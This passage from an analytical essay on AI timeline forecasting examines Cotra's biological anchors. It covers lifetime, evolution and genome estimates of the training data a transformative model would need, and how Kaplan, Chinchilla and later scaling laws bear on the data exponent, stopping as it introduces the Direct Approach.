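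Byrnes also argues that the factor of 1,000 makes no sense because it counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer running at that speed would draw 200 kilowatts, already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000, on the ground that human artefacts are generally less efficient than natural ones, would give 200 megawatts.

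His own guess is that the factor should be well below 1. He notes that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly or by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes vastly longer. Carlsmith's estimate is like the simulation, because it follows the brain's machinery. A programmer who understood what a circuit of 30 neurons was for might be able to replace it with one line of code.

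This argument counts against the factor of 1,000 only if the developer has the brain's algorithm. Carlsmith's figure is the compute needed to run that algorithm, and much of Cotra's factor allows for having to use a worse one that needs more experience. Someone who expects transformative AI to come from neural networks like today's can accept Byrnes's whole argument about double counting and still include a large allowance for data.

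Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that, once researchers understood the algorithm, they would have industrial-scale training systems within ten years and could train a transformative model for under $10 million. He doesn't expect data to delay them. He thinks even 30 years of experience is more than necessary, since the best 15-year-old programmers are better than most adults and did not spend every minute learning. He expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all the experience, with a little practice in the real world at the end.

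Jacob Cannell, whose own forecast compares AI with animal brains, also thinks lifetime learning is the right comparison, but he doesn't rely on an undiscovered algorithm. Networks trained to recognise images predict activity in the visual cortex, and language models predict activity in the brain's language areas. Cannell takes this to mean that artificial and biological networks form similar circuits when they learn from similar data. Vision uses perhaps a tenth of a typical brain's computation, and the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so he expects similar methods to work for movement, navigation and other abilities. What a network can do should then depend mainly on how much computation its training took, and this should be compared with the computation an animal's brain performs while it learns.

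Cannell's evidence is stronger on circuits than on data, because two networks can end up alike after very different amounts of experience. An image network may have needed a great many labelled pictures to learn what an infant learns from a few familiar cups. Whole animals are harder to compare than single brain areas. Hardly anyone has funded a serious attempt to train a network to do everything a cat does, so claims that a model matches a cat or a raven rest largely on impressions.

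### Applying the four tests

The main strength of a lifetime as an anchor is that it can be measured. Its length in seconds is known, and researchers can record what a child hears and sees. But the amounts vary a good deal between families and cultures. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a society of foragers and farmers, which found that adults speak very little directly to children. Those children still learn to talk, so we can't treat either their total or the total for a child who hears much more as the amount a learner needs.

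A unit that applies to both human and model data is harder to find. Subjective seconds seem to be one, but the amount of data in each depends on which human activity the model is supposed to match. Cotra used reading for GPT-3. A model that learned from video would have to process roughly 10^7 bits per subjective second.

Independent methods do not agree either. Carlsmith's main estimates of the brain's computation span about four orders of magnitude, but they are all estimates of the same quantity. The two figures in bits for a lifetime's data differ by six orders of magnitude, and more research would not reconcile them, because one describes behaviour and the other what reaches the brain from the eyes.

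Researchers also disagree on how to convert a person's data to a machine's. Cotra multiplies the lifetime total by 1,000, and Byrnes would multiply it by less than 1. The BabyLM results suggest that the multiplier varies by skill and is much lower for common grammar than for picking up a task from a prompt.

Natural selection may not have set the length of childhood by how much data a brain needs. Each extra year before adulthood gives a child more chances to die without having children, and slows population growth. Our ancestors may therefore have grown up faster than was best for learning, and an AI developer has no reason to copy that compromise.

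## Counting the data in evolution and the genome

The lifetime estimate leaves out what natural selection had already built into a newborn's brain. Two of Cotra's hypotheses allow for it. The evolution hypothesis starts from the computation done by all animal brains in history, and the genome hypothesis starts from the amount of information in human DNA.

### The computation in evolution

The evolution estimate multiplies a length of time by a population and by the computation each animal performs. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life, because nearly all animals have neurons. She rounds this span to 10^16 seconds.

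She uses a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and the species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumes 10^21 animals at 10^4 FLOP/s each. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each now perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were no people for almost all of this period, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same.

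10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is 10^17 times the computation in one human lifetime. She assigns a 10% weight to the hypothesis and another 10% to the possibility that even this much computation would not be enough.

She has good reasons to think a developer could manage with less. The number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can feed, which may be far more than selection needs to compare designs. Luck also strongly affects which animals survive, and an artificial environment could test ability more cleanly. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal brains perform in a second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

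The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Cotra left the median at 10^41 but made the probability fall off slowly below it, in case much smaller amounts would be enough. A comment under *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post about an outside review of her forecast, calls the figure a soft upper bound, meaning an amount that would probably be enough.

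*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 mentorship project by Ahuja and Schmidt, checked Cotra's figure against the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun. It started from a calculation by Ege Erdil, who used Landauer's principle to find the most computation this energy could support. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that plays no part in evolution, he got 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively. These results are close to Cotra's but not fully independent of hers, because converting a brain's energy use into FLOP requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

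None of these methods accounts for luck. People can only ask how intelligence evolved if they live on a planet where it did, so Earth's history may have included very unlikely steps, and a developer who repeated the process might need many attempts. Erdil thought this could raise the estimates by as much as six orders of magnitude. It might add nothing if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last 10 million years, because in the model he used, the last unlikely step came about 300 million years ago.

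### From computation to data

Cotra gives no figure for the amount of data in evolution, but her inputs are enough to calculate the figures in the table. The calculations assume that an average animal lives for a year, and use 300 million as a round number for her "hundreds of millions of generations".

| What counts as one data point | Calculation | Number of data points |
|---|---|---|
| One second of one animal's life | 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals | 10^37 |
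| One animal's whole life | 10^37 ÷ 3 × 10^7 seconds | 3 × 10^29 |
| One generation | Hundreds of millions of generations | 3 × 10^8 |

The first total is 28 orders of magnitude larger than the 10^9 seconds in a human lifetime, and the last is smaller than it. If each generation counts as one data point, evolution had about a thousandth as many data points as GPT-3 had training tokens.

All three counts are defensible. An animal experiences every second of its life, but natural selection doesn't use most of that experience. A mouse that learns where food is doesn't pass that knowledge on in its DNA. Its experience affects the next generation's genes only through how many offspring it leaves, and selection acts on many genes at once across the population.

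The compute total does not determine the amount of data either. Cotra notes that a developer could spend 10^41 FLOP on a very large model with a moderate amount of data, or on a smaller model with more. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would use up that compute in 10^25 subjective seconds, a trillionth of the experience the animals had. A model a hundred times larger would get a hundredth of that.

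### How much information selection adds

One can also count the bits of information that selection adds to a population's genes in each generation, rather than counting experiences. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, describes an old argument that this number is very small. Suppose two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce. Selection has picked one child in eight, which is equivalent to three yes-or-no choices, so it can add at most 3 bits. Over 300 million generations, this comes to at most about 10^9 bits, or roughly 110 megabytes.

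The physicist David MacKay showed that sex makes a large difference. His model appears in "Why have sex? Information acquisition and evolution", a chapter in a draft of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay, 2002). It treats a genome as a string of G bits, each either good or bad for the organism, and defines fitness as the number of good bits. In every generation, the organisms reproduce and the fitter half of the offspring survive.

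Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Most mutations in an already fit organism do harm, and selection can raise average fitness by only about one bit per generation. With sex, each child takes a random mixture of bits from two parents. The number of good bits typically varies between children by about √G, like the number of heads in G coin tosses. Keeping the fitter half can therefore raise average fitness by on the order of √G bits per generation.

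A genome the size of a human's holds around 6 × 10^9 bits, so √G is about 77,000. At that many bits per generation, selection could fill the genome with useful information in roughly a hundred thousand generations, and 300 million generations would supply thousands of times more information than the genome could hold.

Mutation limits how much of this information a species can keep. In MacKay's model, a species with a genome of G bits can tolerate about one harmful error per genome per generation without sex, and about √G with it. If m is the chance that any one bit changes, the largest genome that selection can maintain is about 1/m bits without sex and 1/m² with it. At an error rate of 10^-8, roughly the human rate for each letter of DNA, the limits are 10^8 and 10^16 bits, and the human genome lies between them.

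*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* originally argued for a low limit, but Yudkowsky added a correction after his simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match that limit. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as MacKay's formula predicts.

It is uncertain how close real animals come to MacKay's rate. His model needs many genes that vary in the population and affect fitness independently, but real genes often depend on one another. In *Precision of adaptation*, a talk on evolution as a learning algorithm, Watkins also concludes that sex lets selection transmit much more information, but adds that a species can use this capacity only if its genetic code is distributed. A generation of selection could therefore transmit one bit or tens of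 thousands, depending on how a species reproduces and how its genes interact.

### The genome as a parameter count

The genome hypothesis starts from the human genome rather than the history of evolution. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible chemicals, so each letter holds 2 bits and the genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra uses this number of bytes as the model's parameter count. The model runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, like her brain-sized neural networks, but has 400,000 times fewer parameters. On this view, evolution searched through short genomes that each describe how to grow a large brain, and a developer might be able to search the same way.

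She makes each data point last about as long as a generation, between 1 and 32 subjective years with an average of about five, because the developer is searching for an ability such as learning quickly, which selection improved from one generation to the next. She gives the hypothesis a weight of 10%, and its median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Dividing by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives 3 × 10^17 seconds of experience, or about 10 billion years.

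Her stated median is hard to reproduce from her formula. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters needs about 2 × 10^10 data points, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, over ten times her median. The median fits better with about two data points per parameter. So even when the parameter count comes directly from biology, the amount of data can vary tenfold depending on the rule used to estimate it.

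Cotra offers two ways to read the hypothesis. The first reading is that researchers would actually build a model with so few parameters. She doubts they could do this within a few years, because they would need to understand how genes direct the growth of a brain, or invent something that works equally well. Ordinary training might also fail on such a compact model, or need much more data per parameter than it does today.

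She finds the second reading more plausible. On this reading, the developer trains an ordinary large network mostly on short data points, such as words, and uses the genome only to estimate how many long data points it also needs. If everything evolution encoded about learning over months and years fits into 750 megabytes, there may be relatively little to learn on that timescale. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need years-long data points for only a tiny part of its training.

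### The mouse argument

Against both readings, Cotra points to the mouse. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, and a mouse can learn new tricks. She had estimated that an ordinary network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain would cost about $200 million to train to pick up new video games quickly. If the cost depended on the size of the genome instead, she reasoned, it should be far lower:

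10^11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this comes to $2.7 million (she gives $2.25 million). Researchers could easily have afforded that much and had tried to train models to learn complex new skills, but in 2020 they still had no model that could.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because she uses a different data rule for each estimate. The $200 million figure uses her fitted curve, while the cheaper one assumes one data point per parameter. On the fitted curve, a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters would need about 29 data points per parameter, and training would cost about $77 million. That is roughly a third of the cost of the ordinary network, and more than most research groups would have spent on video games in 2020.

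### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from the size of the genome in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*. Many animals can do much soon after birth, so their genes must supply much of the wiring. But the genes cannot list every connection. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10^14 synapses would take nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, over 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours simple, general circuits.

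In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a small network to act as the genome. Given labels for two neurons in a larger network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network could be several orders of magnitude more compact than the large one. Even so, before any training of its own, the large network sometimes performed almost as well as one trained in the usual way. On harder problems, networks produced this way also adapted better to new tasks.

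These results make the compact model in Cotra's first reading a little less far-fetched, although the networks were tiny compared with a brain. They are weaker evidence about how much data is needed. The researchers found the small network by training on standard datasets, so they showed that a few numbers can describe a useful network, but not that a developer could find those numbers with little data.

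### Whether nature and engineers are comparable

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imagined dialogue with past and present forecasters. In it, a character estimates in about 2006 that evolution performed 10^43 computations. Yudkowsky replies that engineers invent and test designs so differently from natural selection that the number has no bearing on what they will need. Similarly, he argues that although a brain runs on 20 watts, nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

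Karnofsky answered that the number is useful as an upper bound. People can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so an amount that was enough for evolution should be enough for them. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought AI had followed this kind of pattern with computation.

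Other readers thought such a high bound was useless for predicting dates. One reply was that if a student could someday repeat all of evolution's computation in a few hours for $1,000, it would be strange to still expect AI to take centuries. According to Karnofsky, the evolution anchor alone still implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

Karnofsky's argument seems sound for computation, provided that engineers have some method of turning computation into intelligence, but it does not carry over well to data. AI developers have no record of systems reaching an animal's abilities after as much experience as the animal's ancestors had. They also train networks by gradient descent, which uses each data point to calculate which way to shift every parameter, whereas selection provides information only about which organisms left more offspring. Because of such differences,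 Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would cut the weight of the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3%.

### What a rerun of evolution would need

Jennifer Lin questions the proviso about a method. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, which won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, she argues that a developer with 10^41 FLOP would not know which designs to search. Evolution searched a space of possible brains. To repeat that search, a developer would have to specify a space that contains a generally intelligent design and that an algorithm can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do this.

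As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, Lin thinks the space evolution searched was much larger than the range of neural networks in use in 2020. Signals in a brain run forwards and backwards through a complicated network, and the brain's structure changes during life, while an artificial network usually keeps the structure it started with. She suggests estimating the size of the space and then how hard it would be to search, but gives no number.

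Researchers can run such a search when the space is small enough to define. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), a Google project, started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that did best. With training data labelled by randomly generated networks, it rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers had chosen the operations the programs could use and the tasks that decided which programs survived. Lin says nobody can yet make these choices for general intelligence.

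According to a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, Cotra thought that researchers with more computation than a human lifetime uses but less than evolution used, and as much data as they liked, could probably find a way to train a transformative model within a few years. This is a more modest claim than that they would literally rerun evolution. Some of her defenders add that researchers tend to discover good algorithms soon after they have enough computing power to run them. Astral Codex Ten concludes that most of her assumptions have held up better than the challenges to them, though the dates she predicted have not.

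In his forum essay on the evolutionary anchor, Nuño Sempere also pointed out that Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only animals' brains, not the world they evolved in. Ahuja and Schmidt looked at two of his examples. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a simulation of Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29. Either would add a negligible amount to Cotra's estimate.

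But a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. A reader who replied to Sempere allowed 4 × 10^24 FLOP every second for the environment, less than half of what the brains use. That is about one high-end graphics card's computing power for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, but only about 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10^11 FLOP/s, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. Another critic, who wanted to simulate every molecule, reached 10^60.

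Cotra's general defence, that the model will probably take more compute to run than its environment, applies best when the developer can choose an environment that needs little compute. She thought even some abstract mathematical worlds might be rich enough to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They also noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, since the estimate would rest on speculation about how simple a world could have been enough, rather than on what happened in evolution.

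This is as much a data problem as a computation problem, because the animals' experience came from their environment. Spending 10^37 seconds in a simple game could teach a model much less than spending the same time on Earth.

### The anchors against the four tests

| Test | Evolution | Genome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared unit | FLOP for computation; none for experience, since a second of a worm's life is not a subjective second for a large model | Both genomes and parameters store information, but a gene is not a connection strength |
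| Measurable today | The number of nematodes, to within a factor of about 100; past populations only by inference | Yes, very precisely |
| Agreement between methods | About 2 × 10^40 to 10^45 FLOP for energy and brain counts; 3 × 10^8 to 10^37 for data points | Good for total size; poor for how much of it matters to the brain |
| Known conversion to engineering | None | None; even Cotra uses different numbers of data points per parameter |

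The size of the genome is the best measured of the biological quantities in the forecast, but it is also the furthest from being a count of data. The genome is what selection kept, and its size does not indicate how much experience went into it, just as the size of a trained model's file does not indicate how much text the developer used.

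## Deriving the data from measured scaling laws

None of the counts from living things yields a usable number of data points, so forecasters usually rely on measurements of neural networks instead. They train networks of many sizes, work out how much data suits each size, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They then extend the curve to the size they think a transformative model would be. This method uses the brain only to estimate the number of parameters, P.

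This method requires extrapolating far beyond the measured models. The largest model used to fit the best-known scaling law had 16 billion parameters, while Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 3 × 10^14 parameters, almost 20,000 times as many.

### Why larger models should need more data

A straight line has two parameters, or adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and two points determine both. A curve with ten parameters needs at least ten points. Statistical learning theory, which studies when success on training examples will carry over to new ones, extends this reasoning to noisy data and more complicated models. Some of its results suggest that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make the data exponent, α, equal to 1.

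In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, reviews the evidence. Proportional growth holds for perceptrons, which are networks with a single layer. For some other simple cases, theorists have shown that error falls with the square root of both model size and data. If the two sources of error shrink at the same rate, a developer has to increase size and data in proportion to keep the errors balanced. Villalobos adds that researchers dispute how far classical learning theory applies to deep networks, and that other theoretical analyses give different results. He still thinks α = 1 is more likely than not.

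Cotra chose a slower rate of growth:

Data points ≈ 1,700 × P^0.8

Her figure of 6.5 × 10^14 data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters comes from this curve. The number of data points per parameter falls as the model grows, from about 22 at 3 billion parameters to 11 at 100 billion and 2 at 3 × 10^14.

Her forecast uses separate probability distributions for α and K, so it does not treat 0.8 as certain. According to nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the distribution for data scaling is broad and gives substantial weight to proportional or faster growth.

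### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average of ln(1/p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know exactly what a person will write next.

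With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential estimate of the best split. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) summarises their result as the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Dividing 0.27 by 0.73 gives the exponent for data relative to model size, about 0.37, which is less than half of Cotra's. Over the next two years developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

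Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. A developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

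They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and four times as much training data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters. Researchers now call the formula behind the result the Chinchilla law:

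Loss = E + A ÷ P^a + B ÷ D^b

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Experimenters fit all five constants to measured losses.

GPT-3 shows how the terms trade off. Under one set of constants fitted to Chinchilla's data, a model of GPT-3's size trained on 300 billion tokens has a loss 0.19 above the floor, and about 0.13 of that is due to limited data. The same compute could have trained a model less than a third the size, with 51 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which would have lowered the loss to about 0.175 above the floor.

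For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times Cotra's figure. Her curve already gives half as many tokens as the rule at GPT-3's size, which she could check. This factor of 2 accounts for about a third of the difference in orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of 4.4 comes from extending her curve to a model 1,700 times larger with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1.

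### Why the two laws disagreed

Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left the embeddings out of the count and Hoffmann's team included them. The choice hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Kaplan's team studied models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so many were small enough for the choice to matter.

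According to a formula that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models, a network with a million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with a billion has about 1.05 billion. The non-embedding count is a thousand times larger in the second network, but the total is only about 180 times larger. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

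To check this explanation, they used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for models in Kaplan's size range, then analysed the curves without counting embeddings. Model size appeared to grow as compute raised to a power between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

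Tomer Porian and colleagues proposed a partly different explanation the same year. They identified three causes: how researchers counted FLOP, how they increased the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at the start of training, and how carefully they tuned the training algorithm. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, correcting all three moves the exponent for model size from 0.88 to 0.50. The starting value is higher than the 0.73 that Kaplan's team published, but the corrected value agrees with Chinchilla. Pearce and Song found that changing the training schedule had much less effect than changing how they counted parameters.

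Both explanations support Hoffmann's result over Kaplan's. They also show that a well-resourced team can get the exponent badly wrong because of bookkeeping that seems harmless, and that developers may act on the mistake for years.

Even the Chinchilla data do not determine α exactly. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of data grows as P to the power a/b, so α equals a/b. Hoffmann's team published constants that give 0.3392 ÷ 0.2849, or 1.19. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law to the same training runs to correct what they considered minor errors, and their constants give 0.3478 ÷ 0.3658, or 0.95. The two curves are similar within the range of the experiments, but at 3 × 10^14 parameters the original constants give 10^17 tokens and the refitted ones give 3.7 × 10^15, which differ by a factor of about 26.

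### What newer studies find

Recent studies mostly support keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, although they disagree about what it should be. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper did not match the model designs it described. They refitted the law using three ways of counting parameters, whose results differed by up to 15%, and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time.

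They then deliberately distorted the counts to see what it would take to change the result. Doubling or halving every count changed the ratio but left it constant across model sizes. Adding or subtracting the same number from every count had a larger effect, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters moved the exponent a between 0.20 and 0.48, with little change in b. This would put the data exponent anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3. The largest shifts are extreme, since the smallest Chinchilla model had only about 42 million parameters, but they resemble the mistake of leaving out the embeddings.

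The best ratio also depends on the text and the design of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for two collections of web text and several ways of selecting from them, with no significant trend as compute increased. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models that work with molecules instead of ordinary language, the best ratio fell steadily as compute rose from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP. Those are tiny training runs, so the trend may not continue.

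Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Neural Scaling Universality* that a and b are both one third for any language model of the current kind, which would make the ratio constant. The value for data comes from softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax makes learning slow down in a predictable way as the model becomes more confident. The value for size comes from the network's shape. The loss due to limited width is inversely proportional to the width, and the loss due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers. In the best-shaped network, width and depth each grow as the cube root of the parameter count, so both losses fall with an exponent of one third.

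If both exponents are one third, α is exactly 1, and only the constants A and B determine how many tokens each parameter needs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)^3, so it is very sensitive to changes in design. A training method that halved B would cut it to an eighth. Liu and Gore present the one-third exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, but point out that the two published values of b for the Chinchilla data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of a third.

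*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) questions the form of the Chinchilla law. The law adds the loss due to limited model size to the loss due to limited data, which implies that extra data reduces loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. But in Farseer, a set of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, increasing size and data together reduced loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. *Skaling* therefore proposes a law that adds the two terms and raises the sum to a power fitted to the data.

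The new law predicted losses more accurately, with 1.5 to 3 times less error in most tests. The improvement varied for runs much larger than those it was fitted to. The average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the paper's own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer.

Videau and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows in the Farseer runs but rises in their own. The data exponent is about 0.8 for Farseer, the same as Cotra's, and about 1.16 for their own runs. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. Liu and Gore fitted the same Farseer runs and found them consistent with a constant ratio, because they used a different formula, which treats any interaction between model size and data as a small correction.

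### How much the exponent matters

Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of compute-based forecasts, which show how much a forecast changes when one input changes. The effect of α depends on what else the forecaster keeps fixed.

If K stays at 1,700, raising α by 0.1 multiplies the data needed for 3 × 10^14 parameters by (3 × 10^14)^0.1, which is 28, or 1.45 orders of magnitude. But K and α come from the same fit, so changing α alone produces a curve that no longer matches the measurements. If K is adjusted so that the curve still passes through the amount of data observed at, say, 10^11 parameters, the higher α affects the estimate only over the 3,000-fold increase in size from there to 3 × 10^14. The estimate then rises by a factor of 3,000^0.1, which is 2.2, or 0.35 orders of magnitude.

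The table shows both calculations. In the last column, every curve passes through the same point as Cotra's curve at 10^11 parameters, which is 1.1 × 10^12 data points.

| Data exponent, α | Data points with K fixed at 1,700 | Data points with the curve fixed at 10^11 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
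| 0.9 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 1.0 | 5 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^17 |

A reader who commented on Villalobos's post used the first calculation, or something close to it. The reader took the exponents in the post's graph of scaling results from the literature to range from about 0.3 to 1.6. Starting from 10^14 data points at α = 0.8, they estimated in their head that the number of data points could be as low as 10^7 or as high as 10^24, and suggested that this left about 15 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the compute needed for transformative AI.

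With the curve fixed at 10^11 parameters, the same range of exponents gives a spread of about 4.5 orders of magnitude. The larger figure requires curves that contradict existing models. For example, at α = 0.3 and K = 1,700, a model with 10^11 parameters would need only about 3 million data points, and nobody has trained a good language model of that size on so little text.

Villalobos said the reader's summary was not quite right. He thought the graph was too noisy to outweigh the theoretical case for α = 1, and that some published exponents were probably wrong because the experiments had not found the best settings. His own doubts were mainly about how much experience each data point takes.

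For language models, the plausible range of exponents is now narrower than the one on his graph. The Chinchilla ratio gives 2 trillion tokens at 10^11 parameters. Scaling from there to 3 × 10^14 parameters requires 1.2 × 10^15 tokens with an exponent of 0.8 and 2.1 × 10^16 with an exponent of 1.16, which differ by a factor of about 18. The uncertainty about the model's size matters more, because Cotra's range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters spans a factor of 10,000, and with an exponent of 1 the data requirement varies by the same factor.

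The effect of an error in α also grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Cotra notes that uncertainty about α has less effect on her genome hypothesis, because its 7.5 × 10^8 parameters are similar to the number in existing models. If developers train larger models and measure the best amount of data for them, the extrapolation to 3 × 10^14 parameters will be shorter, and any error in α will matter less.

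This applies to pretraining on text. Forecasters can fix the curve at 10^11 parameters only because developers have trained language models of about that size. If a transformative model had to learn mainly from long tasks by reinforcement learning, forecasters would have no comparable measurement to fix the curve to, and any error in K would carry over in full to the data estimate.

### A rule for dividing compute

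In a comment under nostalgebraist's post, Jacob Hilton estimated how the Chinchilla result would affect Cotra's forecast. He calculated that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, changing α from 0.8 to 1 increases the compute needed to train it tenfold. He thought this would delay the projected date by a few years, to the extent that one relied on the neural network hypotheses.

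Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the discovery should bring transformative AI closer, because developers now knew how to reach any level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that this was true in the real world, unless data became hard to obtain, but explained why the forecast moved later instead. Cotra bases the number of parameters on the brain, so it doesn't fall when developers learn that smaller models trained on more data work better. The only change in the forecast is that a model of that fixed size should be trained on more data, which takes more compute. Kokotajlo's solution was to lower the estimate of how many parameters the model needs.

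The Chinchilla rule gives the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Cotra's forecast requires the minimum amount of data a brain-sized model would need to be good enough to transform the economy, and the rule does not give that minimum.

For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the two data estimates give nearly the same loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss would be 1.829 with 6.5 × 10^14 tokens and 1.825 with 6 × 10^15 tokens, so about nine times as much data lowers it by about a quarter of one percent. Neither scaling law relates loss to abilities such as doing research, so this improvement could be trivial or could be enough to make a model capable of research.

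### Starting from the error instead

One way to close the gap is to choose the loss first and calculate model size and data from it. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI did this in 2023 and called their method the Direct Approach. The forum post *Now this is forecasting* explains that the name refers to predicting performance directly from scaling laws and other measurements, whereas Cotra's method relies on an analogy between AI systems and brains.

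The target is a model whose writing readers cannot distinguish from a person's in a long text, such as a scientific paper.

1. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person would be to write each token, and how likely the model would be to write it. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text and updates them after every token.
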